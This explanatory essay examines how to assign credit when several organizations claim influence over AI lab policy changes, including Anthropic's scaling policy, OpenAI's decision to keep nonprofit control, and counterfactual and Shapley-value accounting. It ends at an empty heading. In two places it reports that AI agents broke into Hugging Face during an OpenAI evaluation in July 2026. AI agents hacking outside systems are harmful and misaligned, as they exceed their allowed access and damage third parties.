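# When several organizations claim credit for one AI lab policy change

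## What it means to claim credit for a lab's policy change

In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which called for stricter safeguards if a model passed a set threshold of dangerous capability. By December 2025 twelve companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published policies of roughly this type, and several parties have described their own part in that. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems, writes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the concept in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he worked with METR that year to develop and pitch the basic idea. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, describes the adoption of broadly similar frameworks by OpenAI and Google DeepMind within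 a few months as a success of the original. These statements can all be true, but a donor who wants to know how much safety a dollar buys can't credit each party with the full result, because that would count the same policies three times.

### Labs, changes and claimants

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. A policy change occurs when a lab adopts or drops a commitment, rule, structure or practice, or keeps one it had planned to drop, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it kept its nonprofit in control. A claimant is any person or organization that someone credits with helping to cause the change, such as a nonprofit, funder, researcher, official or lab employee.

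This account applies whether or not the change was a good one. Anthropic's February 2026 version of its policy dropped some old requirements and added public goals that the company does not treat as hard commitments. Karnofsky writes that he takes "significant responsibility for this change", and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, also names him as the person who led the work. He expected some people to be upset. He is making the same causal claim whether readers take his statement as an admission because they dislike the new version or as a claim of credit because they like it.

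It also helps to specify which change a claim is about, since each of the twelve companies' policies is a separate change. METR's claim is about the concept, while Anthropic's is about what two competitors did afterwards. The policies also differ a good deal. METR finds capability thresholds, the core of Anthropic's original design, in nine of the twelve, but not in those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. The claim that METR's idea spread to twelve companies is therefore weaker for those three.

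### What each kind of claimant supplies

Some claimants supply the idea behind a policy. METR says that it prototyped a way for developers to scale their planned safeguards to measured capabilities, and that many developers have since adopted policies built on it. Someone must also write a text that a company could adopt, and different people may do that work. METR offers example drafts, which it labels illustrative, on its *Published company policies* page and invites labs considering a policy to get in touch.

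Campaigners supply public pressure, but it is hard to tell whether that pressure caused a lab to change its policy. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders who raise concerns, began a campaign with more than 35 signatories asking AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. Five months later Anthropic published one, covering suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) mentions the campaign as context but does not say that it caused the publication. AIWI also praises Anthropic for being the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal.

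The five months establish the order of events but very little else, because other explanations are easy to find. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had made the same demand in its AI Safety Index, as the appeal *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* notes. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI had published its own policy in October 2024, after a public row over its restrictive non-disclosure agreements, and that in September 2025 California had enacted SB 53, a law that extended protection for AI whistleblowers and that Anthropic openly supported. Anthropic may also simply have wanted to publish its policy.

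Officials can make safety policies a legal requirement. SB 53 obliges large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk, so a company it covers that might have let a voluntary policy lapse now has a legal reason to keep one. Governments can also obtain promises without passing a law. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies, and those that published afterwards may have done so because of that promise rather than Anthropic's example. Others also claim some credit for the law itself. Anthropic says that the principles behind the voluntary policies helped to inform SB 53 and similar rules in New York and the European Union, and Karnofsky lists feeding into regulation among the original goals of the effort.

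Funders usually influence a lab indirectly, by giving money to other organizations. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient had helped to start, to analyze the breach. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". That is plausible for Redwood, which received a $36 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025, but the claim is only about whether such organizations would exist. If OpenAI changed a practice because of Redwood's analysis, Redwood and Coefficient could each list the same change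 in an annual report.

Employees argue for changes inside the company. Karnofsky says he had pushed for the 2026 revision for about a year. Outsiders seldom see this work, and it costs donors nothing when the lab pays the salary. One person can also have more than one role. Karnofsky helped supply the idea from outside in 2023 and was arguing from inside by 2025, so his work could appear in both METR's history and Anthropic's.

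A lab's executives and board make the final decision, and the policy can't change without it. It's still easy to overlook the lab when assigning credit, because nobody is asking donors to fund it. Labs can overlook others too. Anthropic never mentions METR in its 2026 account of why it wrote the original policy.

### Three questions inside the word "credit"

People who argue about credit may be asking what explains the change, who deserves reward for it, or where the next dollar of funding should go. An honest answer to one of these questions can badly mislead a listener who had another in mind.

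Explaining why a lab changed its policy is a historical question. An evaluator reads documents, interviews the people who decided and tests rival explanations. The resulting account can name as many causes as there were, without dividing 100 percent of the credit among them. This work is still hard. Kane, Levine and colleagues write in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work* that evaluators of advocacy have lacked good, rigorous examples of how to study cause and effect. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review goes further and argues that causal chains in politics are so unclear that it is almost impossible to evaluate a particular project, as opposed to a whole organization or field.

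Deciding whom to reward raises questions that the causal history doesn't settle, such as how hard each organization worked, what it risked, and what a prize will encourage people to do next. One AI company answered AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, and someone might think AIWI deserves recognition for persisting even if every lab that later published would have done so anyway. Large sums can depend on such judgments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker financed by the investor Jaan Tallinn and others, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for initiating supervised inspections between frontier labs. If two labs and a nonprofit broker such an inspection together, somebody will have to decide how much each receives.

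Where a donor should give next depends on what each organization will do with the money. METR describes its work on capability-based safeguards as something it did "previously", and says it now focuses on measuring what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. A donor who gives to METR in 2026 because of its 2023 idea is therefore mostly funding that measurement research, which may well be worth funding. The earlier success is still evidence that METR's staff have good ideas and that labs listen to them.

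An organization contributed to a policy change if it was one of the causes, no matter how much of the change it caused. Its counterfactual impact is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without that organization.

METR's statement that it introduced the concept is a claim of contribution, and it leaves open whether somebody else would have proposed something similar a few months later. Evaluators often choose to establish only contribution. AEA365, a blog for professional evaluators, recommends contribution analysis when a client needs a credible case that an organization helped, more than proof or a measure of how much it helped. The Center for High Impact Philanthropy's *Impact Myths* warns donors against focusing too narrowly on attribution, and suggests that a group can be "part of the winning team" without being solely responsible for the win.

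Berger's remark about Redwood is a counterfactual claim about what the world would lack without philanthropy. Karnofsky makes a counterfactual claim too. He believes that Anthropic's models would be less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) for certain dangerous uses "in the absence of something very much like the RSP". If he is right, having a policy of that kind made a difference. It doesn't follow that any particular author of this policy did, because someone else might have written something very much like it.

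### How much money depends on the answer

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the grantmaking platform Manifund updates regularly, gives figures for thirteen funders as of November 1, 2026. These figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
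| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |
| Sum | about $566 million | about $1.85 billion |

These are rough numbers, and Manifund calls many of them best guesses. The forecasts in particular change over time. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated Longview's 2026 giving by doubling the growth in its lifetime total over half a year, which comes to about $354 million. By November the figure was $200 million. Manifund also warns that even this tally of money going in may count some of it twice, as when Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organization that makes its own grants, though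 Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to change the overall picture.

The growth is not in much doubt. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. (The 2025 figure is lower than Manifund's because Manifund adds up two whole funds.) Coefficient also expects to keep turning down many good proposals in favor of its most important bets, so it still has to compare organizations. If mistaken ideas about credit misdirected one percent of the giving these funders expect for 2026, that would be about $18.5 million, roughly three times what Manifund's own platform gave out in 2025.

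Grantmakers are deciding faster as well. Coefficient committed $352 million to AI work in August 2026, and it approved $10 million for a new institute twelve days after the first conversation. That speed may be justified, given how soon Coefficient thinks transformative AI could arrive. But nobody can interview everyone behind a lab's decision in twelve days, so grantmakers probably have to rely more on what applicants say about their own record.

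### An invented case with three parties

In real cases, people rarely agree on what would have happened without a given organization's work. We can stipulate this in an invented case, so that any remaining disagreement is about how to count each organization's contribution.

Suppose a frontier lab adopts a safety policy worth 100 points, where a point is an arbitrary unit of good done. Three parties worked for it:

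| Party | What it did | Cost to donors |
|---|---|---|
| R, a research group | Drafted the policy | $2 million |
| C, a campaign group | Pressed the lab to adopt it | $1 million |
| S, staff at the lab | Argued for it internally | Nothing |

Donors could also give to X, a charity that had no part in the policy. X yields 40 points per $1 million on its own and can use more money.

The case has two versions, which differ only in what it took for the lab to change its policy. In version 1, all three parties were necessary. If any one of R, C and S had been missing, the lab would have adopted nothing, which scores 0 points.

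In version 2, the lab would have changed its policy given R's draft and either C's campaign or S's argument. The draft alone would not have been enough, and C and S together would have achieved nothing without a draft to argue for.

Either way, the lab's leadership adopts the policy whenever those conditions hold, so it does not count as a fourth party. All three parties acted in both versions. Someone who looked only at the record would find the same draft, campaign, internal argument and policy, and could not tell which version had taken place.

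## OpenAI's decision to keep nonprofit control: one change, many claimants

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan to remove its business from its nonprofit's control. Two state attorneys general, a rival billionaire, several advocacy groups and some of OpenAI's former employees had all opposed or questioned the plan. They did much of this in public, so it's fairly easy to find out who did what and when. But as in the three-party example, a list of who acted isn't enough to determine whose work mattered, which is much harder to find out.

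### From the December plan to the October settlement

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit capped what investors could earn, and its board kept control of the subsidiary.

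In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers, former OpenAI employees and others, opposed the plan. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) recounts that the PBC was to "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI wanted the change so that it could raise money. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, says that many potential investors had turned the company down because of its unusual structure, and that the money it did raise depended on changing that structure soon.

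OpenAI changed course on May 5, 2025, announcing that the nonprofit would control the new PBC and hold a large block of its shares (OpenAI, 2025). It kept most of the December plan, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that nonprofit control was the one key difference. OpenAI would still remove the caps on investors' profits, and it left the word "control" largely undefined. A week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) warned the attorneys general that a controlling shareholder can normally elect directors and sometimes remove them, but can't manage the company, which the nonprofit's board could do at the time.

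Attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California negotiated the details. Under Delaware law, the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. In October 2025, Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, subject to conditions. Not For Private Gain counts these as 20 concessions.

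Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. The nonprofit's board alone appoints those directors. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The PBC must report publicly every year on its progress toward the mission, and the attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control. The memorandum's first item, a promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California, does not concern safety.

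Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed how the settlement was working in September 2026 and found some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no resistance. But the coalition found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Ten months after the restructuring, OpenAI had not yet named the second nonprofit-only director, which it had promised to do within a year.

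The coalition's larger worry was the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On June 27, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the same evaluation and advised that they did not need to stop it. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation, but outsiders don't know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

### Who acted, and when

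Musk, who had left OpenAI and started a competitor, sued early, in August 2024, to stop the company from abandoning what he saw as its founding promise. In February 2025 he led a group of investors who offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI. In March, as Fortune (2025) reported, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers left for trial the question of whether Musk's donations had created a binding charitable trust. Shortly before the May reversal, the judge trimmed the lawsuit but let significant claims proceed, including one of fraud, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI drops plans to convert company to a for-profit business* (2025).

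Fortune (2026) reports that Musk lost in May 2026, when a jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS. The verdict is weak evidence about whether the lawsuit affected OpenAI in 2025, because the company still faced a trial then and couldn't know how it would end.

Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the review to news of OpenAI's plans. Around the turn of the year, she filed a brief in Musk's case telling the court about her review. Her office hired outside lawyers and the financial advisers Moelis & Company. A spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the state rarely intervenes this way, and that when it does, the case usually concerns a nonprofit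 hospital.

Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for safe AI, filed a brief in December 2024 asking the court to block the restructuring. Encode (2024) argued that OpenAI had made binding commitments to the public and that losing nonprofit control would undermine them. The judge accepted the brief but refused one from a group of former OpenAI employees, saying that it made factual assertions and didn't help her with the legal questions.

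Other opponents wrote to the attorneys general. On April 9, 2025, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Not For Private Gain wrote to both attorneys general on April 17. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote more than once, and in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* it urged them to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. In June 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, published *The OpenAI Files*, an archive that documents, among other things, OpenAI directors' financial ties to the company.

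These parties overlap. Five people signed Not For Private Gain's May letter: a former OpenAI employee, a law professor, a lawyer from Encode, and two lawyers from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which the litigator Tyler Whitmer founded in 2024. SiliconANGLE mentions an April appeal to the attorneys general by former OpenAI employees, which is almost certainly the coalition's April letter. So LASST and Encode could each list the same letters in an annual report, and someone else could cite those letters as proof that former employees have influence.

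The nonprofit's own board made the final decision. It had been considering a new structure for about a year.

### What the parties say about their own influence

OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, wrote that the company decided to keep nonprofit control "after hearing from civic leaders and engaging in constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general's offices. In a letter ten days later, OpenAI also cited "serious deliberation" by the board. The letter mentions Musk only as a competitor running a campaign of harassment.

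Jennings makes the most direct claim. Her office says that OpenAI changed its plan "after engagement and prompting by Jennings and her colleague" (Bonta), and that she then secured further commitments as a condition of not objecting.

Whitmer claimed less credit when he discussed the outcome in November 2025 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, in an episode titled *OpenAI*. He gave the attorneys general "a lot of credit" and described his coalition as unpaid help for their staff. In his view, outside advocates showed the officials that they had public support for taking on a rich opponent, and explained why ordinary questions of corporate governance matter more at a company that expects to build AGI. He said the pressure felt as if it had a big impact, but added, "I don't think we'll ever really know to the extent it's even knowable."

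The coalition claimed even less credit in its written statements. In May it wrote that the reversal showed the board was "responsive to external concerns", and in November it credited the attorneys general with extracting the concessions.

Musk's side did not claim victory. His lawyer Marc Toberoff called the reversal "a transparent dodge" in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Says OpenAI Reform Proposal 'Changes Nothing'* (2025). After the October settlement, he said in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) that the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct". Musk could hardly have claimed victory while his lawsuit was pending, because doing so would have undercut his grounds for suing.

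Robert Weissman of Public Citizen also declined to call it a win. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports concerns about the settlement from other advocates and experts.

### How process tracing tests a claim

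Process tracing is a way to judge causal claims about a single event when there are no similar events for a statistical comparison. The investigator spells out how the alleged cause would have produced the result, works out what traces each step would leave, and looks for them. A trace's weight as evidence depends on how likely it would be if the claim were true, compared with if it were false.

A hoop test checks for evidence that should almost certainly exist if a claim is true. For example, if a campaigner says that a letter changed a board's mind, the letter must have arrived before the board decided. A claim that fails the test is very unlikely to be true. False claims often pass, so passing doesn't show that a claim is true.

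A smoking-gun test is a search for evidence that would be very unlikely if the claim were false, such as board minutes recording that the directors changed their vote because of that letter. Finding such minutes would nearly prove the claim, but failing to find them would mean little, since most boards either don't record such reasons or don't publish them.

Some invented probabilities show the difference. Suppose that an investigator starts out thinking that a claim is as likely to be true as false.

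| | Hoop test | Smoking-gun test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | 95% | 30% |
| Chance of the evidence if the claim is false | 60% | 2% |
| Belief in the claim after finding the evidence | 61% | 94% |
| Belief in the claim after finding that it is missing | 11% | 42% |

The beliefs come from Bayes' rule. With even starting odds, the belief after finding the evidence is the chance of finding it if the claim is true, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance of finding it if the claim is false. For the smoking gun, this is 30 / (30 + 2), or about 94 percent.

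Even a smoking gun shows only that somebody contributed. It doesn't show that OpenAI would have gone ahead with the December plan without them.

### What the timing rules out

Some claimants acted too late to have influenced the May reversal, though they could have influenced the October conditions. *The OpenAI Files* came out in June, so it can't have caused the reversal, but it may have made the attorneys general more careful about directors' independence. Not For Private Gain's letter of May 12 also came too late to have caused the reversal. Its letter of April 17 arrived 18 days before the reversal and could have influenced it, as could the EyesOnOpenAI petition, Encode's brief, Musk's lawsuit and Jennings's review.

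The timing counts against a bolder claim, that campaigners got the attorneys general involved in the first place. Delaware's review began about two months before Encode filed its brief and six months before the petition and the coalition's first letter, so none of these can have started it. Whitmer similarly says that Jennings was already paying attention around the time of the December announcement. The timing doesn't rule out his claim that advocates strengthened the officials' resolve, because that claim concerns what happened afterwards.

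Musk's lawsuit came before Delaware's review. In January 2025 his side complained that the state was late, according to Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025). But he doesn't seem to have influenced the decision through the attorneys general. Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Bonta refused to join the suit in April, saying Musk had not shown that it would benefit the public and appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes.

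The ruling for Musk came just before the reversal, but the timing fits other explanations about equally well. In the four weeks before the reversal, OpenAI also faced the petition, the coalition's letter and talks with two attorneys general. The ruling could still have played a part, since a company that has just learned it must face a fraud claim might well want to look more faithful to its charity.

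Musk may also have influenced the outcome unintentionally. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off Musk's takeover bid. If so, the board was already considering one form of nonprofit control two months before the April letters, which weakens the case that those letters gave OpenAI the idea. The board could still have needed pressure to commit to such rights in May.

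### What OpenAI's explanation is worth

If the attorneys general helped change the plan, we would expect OpenAI to mention them, and it did, so they pass this hoop test. The mention isn't a smoking gun, because OpenAI still needed both offices not to object and would probably have thanked them for constructive dialogue even if the board had decided for its own reasons.

The same statement gives almost no evidence of whether Musk's lawsuit mattered, because OpenAI was fighting him in court and would have left him out either way.

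"Civic leaders" is vague. OpenAI may have meant the commission of advisers it had set up from the nonprofit world. But its letter to Bonta also refers to the "civic and nonprofit leaders who filed this Petition", so the phrase may include EyesOnOpenAI, even though the letter calls that group's arguments serious misconceptions.

OpenAI's statement also leaves out the possibility that the company gave up little by keeping the nonprofit in control. PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* quotes Altman saying the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us". If investors mainly wanted ordinary shares without profit caps, the board could give them that and still leave the nonprofit in control. In that case, fairly light pressure might have been enough, and several of the claimants might each have applied enough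 on their own.

The best evidence for any claimant concerns the October conditions. A signed agreement makes California Attorney General Bonta's consent depend on them, so his office very likely had some influence on the terms. But some of the 20 concessions were not new. OpenAI had told Bonta on May 15 that the nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time. The October agreement adds something by making that promise enforceable, but anyone who counts the May reversal and this concession as two wins is partly counting the same thing twice.

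### The word "primacy"

Whitmer pointed to one possible sign of his coalition's influence. One of the agreements with the attorneys general used the word "primacy", which he said isn't a standard term and had appeared in his coalition's advocacy. He suggested that the officials might have been reading that advocacy closely, but said he didn't know.

California's memorandum does not contain the word, so he was presumably thinking of Delaware's Statement of No Objection. Jennings's press release about that statement uses the word repeatedly, for instance in the phrase "ongoing primacy of the nonprofit's public safety mission".

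But OpenAI had used the word first. The coalition's own May letter quotes a 2023 page of OpenAI's website, which said the for-profit's operating agreement encoded the "primacy of the mission above all". A Delaware lawyer could have found the term there without reading any of the coalition's letters. Suppose the word had a 60 percent chance of turning up if the officials drew on the coalition's work and a 40 percent chance if they didn't. An investigator who began at 50 percent would then end at 60 percent, far below the 94 percent for the smoking gun above.

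The coalition's requests are better evidence than its vocabulary. In May it asked the attorneys general to ensure that the PBC's certificate of incorporation put the mission ahead of all other interests and that the nonprofit had the power to fire the PBC's directors. OpenAI accepted a version of the first request that covers only safety and security, and the nonprofit can now remove directors. But OpenAI's operating agreement had put the mission ahead of profit since 2019, so any careful lawyer trying to preserve the old safeguards might have asked for the same things. Only the attorneys general's offices could provide evidence to distinguish these explanations, such as working drafts or their own account of which submissions they used.

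As things stand, the attorneys general have a strong claim to have shaped the October terms and a good one to have influenced the May reversal. The advocates' claim to have helped the attorneys general is plausible and consistent with the timeline, but it rests mostly on participants' impressions. Musk's influence could have been large or close to zero.

### How big was the win?

Before anyone can divide the credit for a win, they need to know how much there is to divide. Not For Private Gain compared the outcome with OpenAI's earlier structure and with the December plan. Some of its main findings were these:

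| | Earlier structure, 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | None | Approves safety and security decisions, appoints directors |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant of undisclosed value |

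The outcome is clearly better than the December plan in most rows. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that he had no doubt about this. Jennings's press release uses the same baseline, since it begins the story with OpenAI's proposal to remove the nonprofit from oversight.

It is much less clear that the new arrangement improves on the earlier structure. Taylor called the two "extremely close", which would mean the win was mostly an avoided loss. The table suggests that he overstated the similarity, because the nonprofit gave up management control and its claim on AGI. But the earlier safeguards may have been weaker in practice than on paper. Whitmer said it had been unclear whether the attorneys general were watching OpenAI at all. They now meet regularly with its executives and can sue if it breaks specific promises. Whitmer thought one could at least reasonably argue that the public was better off.

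Whitmer considers the settlement a bad deal compared with the founding ideal, in which a nonprofit would develop AGI and keep it out of the hands of profit-seeking investors. Toberoff uses about the same standard when he says that private persons will still benefit from charitable assets. He and Jennings can therefore agree on nearly every fact in the table and still disagree about whether there is any credit to claim.

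The choice of baseline can also be strategic. Whitmer wondered whether OpenAI had made an extreme opening offer in December so that its critics would later celebrate a compromise, but he did not claim that it had. Campaigners may be tempted to treat the worst proposal as certain to go through, because defeating it then looks like a greater achievement.

In the three-party example, the policy is worth 100 points compared with no policy. Suppose the lab already had a policy worth 130 points and had announced plans to scrap it. After pressure from R, C and S, the lab adopts the 100-point policy instead. The three parties have gained 100 points compared with the announced plan, but the new policy is still 30 points worse than the old one.

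The announced plan is the right baseline for their impact only if the lab would have carried it out. If a regulator would have insisted on a 60-point policy anyway, the three of them together added 40. Jennings had opened her review two months before OpenAI published its plan in December, so the plan might never have taken effect in full, even without the advocates.

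## Counterfactual impact, and why claims can add up to more than the whole

The same subtraction works for a single party. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes it as a formula:

Counterfactual impact of a party = value of the world − value of the world without that party

The first value describes what happened, but the second is always an estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the party. The estimate has to include what others would have done in the party's absence, which may differ from what they actually did. For example, if a campaign group had never started, a research group might have hired its own campaigner. An investigator who overlooks this will overstate the campaign group's impact. The fixed outcomes in the three-party example already include any such reactions.

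In version 1, where all three parties were necessary, R's impact is 100 − 0 = 100 points. The same goes for C and for S. Their impacts add up to 300 points, three times what the policy is worth.

In version 2, where R's draft needed support from only one of C and S, R's impact is still 100. C's impact is 100 − 100 = 0, because S's argument would have been enough without C. S's impact is also 0, because C's campaign would have been enough without S.

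| Who is missing | Points lost in version 1 | Points lost in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| R | 100 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 0 |
| S | 100 | 0 |
| Sum of the three rows above | 300 | 100 |
| C and S together | 100 | 100 |
| All three together | 100 | 100 |

The sum for version 2 equals the value of the policy only by coincidence. C and S together made a difference of 100 points, while their separate impacts add up to 0. If any two of the three parties had been enough, each would have had an impact of 0, and so the sum would also be 0. With three parties who help and never hinder each other, the sum can be anywhere from 0 to 300.

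### The hidden premise

It's tempting to look at the figure of 300 and decide that the formula must be wrong. Spelled out for version 1, the argument goes like this:

1. The formula correctly measures each party's impact.
2. Without R, the lab would have adopted nothing. The same is true of C and of S, so each had an impact of 100.
3. The impact of several parties together is the sum of their separate impacts.
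4. So R, C and S together had an impact of 300.
5. But the whole policy was worth only 100, so step 1 must be wrong.

People rarely state step 3, because it looks like plain arithmetic. In 2018 John Halstead, a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, argued that the formula is fine and step 3 is the false step.

His example concerns a donor named Darren and Giving What We Can, an organization that asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. Darren gives $1 million over his lifetime. Suppose that Giving What We Can influences nobody else's money, and that Darren would have done no good with his own if he hadn't heard of it. Effective charities would lose $1 million if Darren were absent, the same amount if Giving What We Can were absent, and still only $1 million if both were absent.

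Halstead explains that each subtraction compares the actual world with a different hypothetical one. If Darren didn't exist, Giving What We Can would still be there looking for members, and without Giving What We Can, Darren would still have his money and spend it on something else. Getting $2 million requires combining these into one impossible world, where Darren doesn't exist and also behaves as he would have if he had never heard of Giving What We Can. The world with neither of them is different again, and its value has to be calculated separately.

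A little algebra shows when counterfactual impacts can be added. Let V(both) be the value of the world with both Darren and Giving What We Can (GWWC), V(Darren) the value with only Darren, V(GWWC) the value with only GWWC, and V(neither) the value with neither.

Sum of separate impacts = [V(both) − V(GWWC)] + [V(both) − V(Darren)]

Joint impact = V(both) − V(neither)

Setting these equal and canceling one V(both) from each side leaves:

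V(both) − V(GWWC) = V(Darren) − V(neither)

Darren adds $1 million when Giving What We Can exists (the left side) and nothing when it doesn't (the right side). So adding the two impacts gives the correct total only if Darren's contribution is the same with or without the organization. The sum is too large when the parties need each other and too small when they can replace each other.

In one of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob each put $1,000 into a separate project worth 10 units of good. Each has an impact of 10, which adds up to the 20 units of good done. If they pool the money for one project that needs all $2,000 and is worth 15 units, each has an impact of 15, and their claims add up to 30. People trying to change a lab's policy are usually more like the pooled donors, or like C and S in version 2, because a draft is worth more with a campaign behind it and a second campaign is often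 worth less than the first.

Sempere doesn't dispute this arithmetic. He calls the counterfactual function well defined but says it doesn't do what he expects of an impact measure when several parties are involved. He prefers the Shapley value, which assigns each party a share so that the shares always add up to the total. Halstead's argument shows that R, C and S can each truthfully say "without us, nothing would have happened", but whether a donor should rely on such statements is a separate dispute.

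Courts accept that an event can have several causes, each of which was necessary for it to happen. The Ninth Circuit's *Civil Rights Title VII Disparate Treatment Because of Defined*, a model instruction for American juries in job discrimination cases, uses the example of a car accident that happened both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal a turn. The cars would not have collided if either driver had avoided their mistake, so each mistake was a cause of the same accident.

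### Redundant parties

The zeros in version 2 are harder to accept than the 300. C's campaign was enough to get R's draft adopted, and so was S's argument. Yet each has zero counterfactual impact, the same as X, the charity that had nothing to do with the policy. This is redundancy, where the change would have happened even if any one of several claimants had been absent.

Sempere gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each had a counterfactual impact of zero. (In practice, losing one might have delayed the spread of calculus, and preventing that delay would count as impact.) Another of his examples has the same structure as version 2. An organization has a job worth 100 units of good and seven qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. The organization's impact is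 100 units, and each applicant's is zero, even for the one who gets the job and does the work.

In a larger example from Halstead, 100 groups work for a policy change, and any 50 of them would have been enough to achieve it. Without any one group, the other 99 would still have succeeded, so each group's impact is zero. The change would still have happened without 50 of the groups, but not without 51.

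Sempere and Halstead draw opposite lessons from these cases. Sempere thinks a measure has failed if it finds that neither Newton nor Leibniz had any impact. Halstead thinks his 100 groups show the problem with dividing up credit, because a donor who funded one group changed nothing, and giving that group a hundredth of the credit would suggest she did. Sempere is right if the question is where calculus came from, since a historian can't leave out both inventors, but Halstead is right if a donor wants to know what her money changed.

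The zeros depend on hindsight, though. A donor considering C in advance doesn't know whether S will speak up. Suppose she is sure R will finish the draft but thinks there is a 30 percent chance that S will quit or get overruled before making the case. C's expected impact is then 0.3 × 100 = 30 points. If S does make the case, C will have had no impact, but the donor's estimate was still reasonable when she made it.

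Uncertainty about the past works the same way. An outsider who thinks versions 1 and 2 are equally likely should give C an expected impact of 50 points, halfway between 100 and 0, and R the full 100. This uncertainty is probably normal for anyone who evaluates work on lab policy, since the public record looks the same in both versions.

Several of the parties that opposed OpenAI's December plan may each have applied enough pressure to cause the May 2025 reversal on their own. If so, none of them had much counterfactual impact on it. Together they may still have changed the outcome, because OpenAI might well have carried out the plan if nobody had objected.

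### The but-for test

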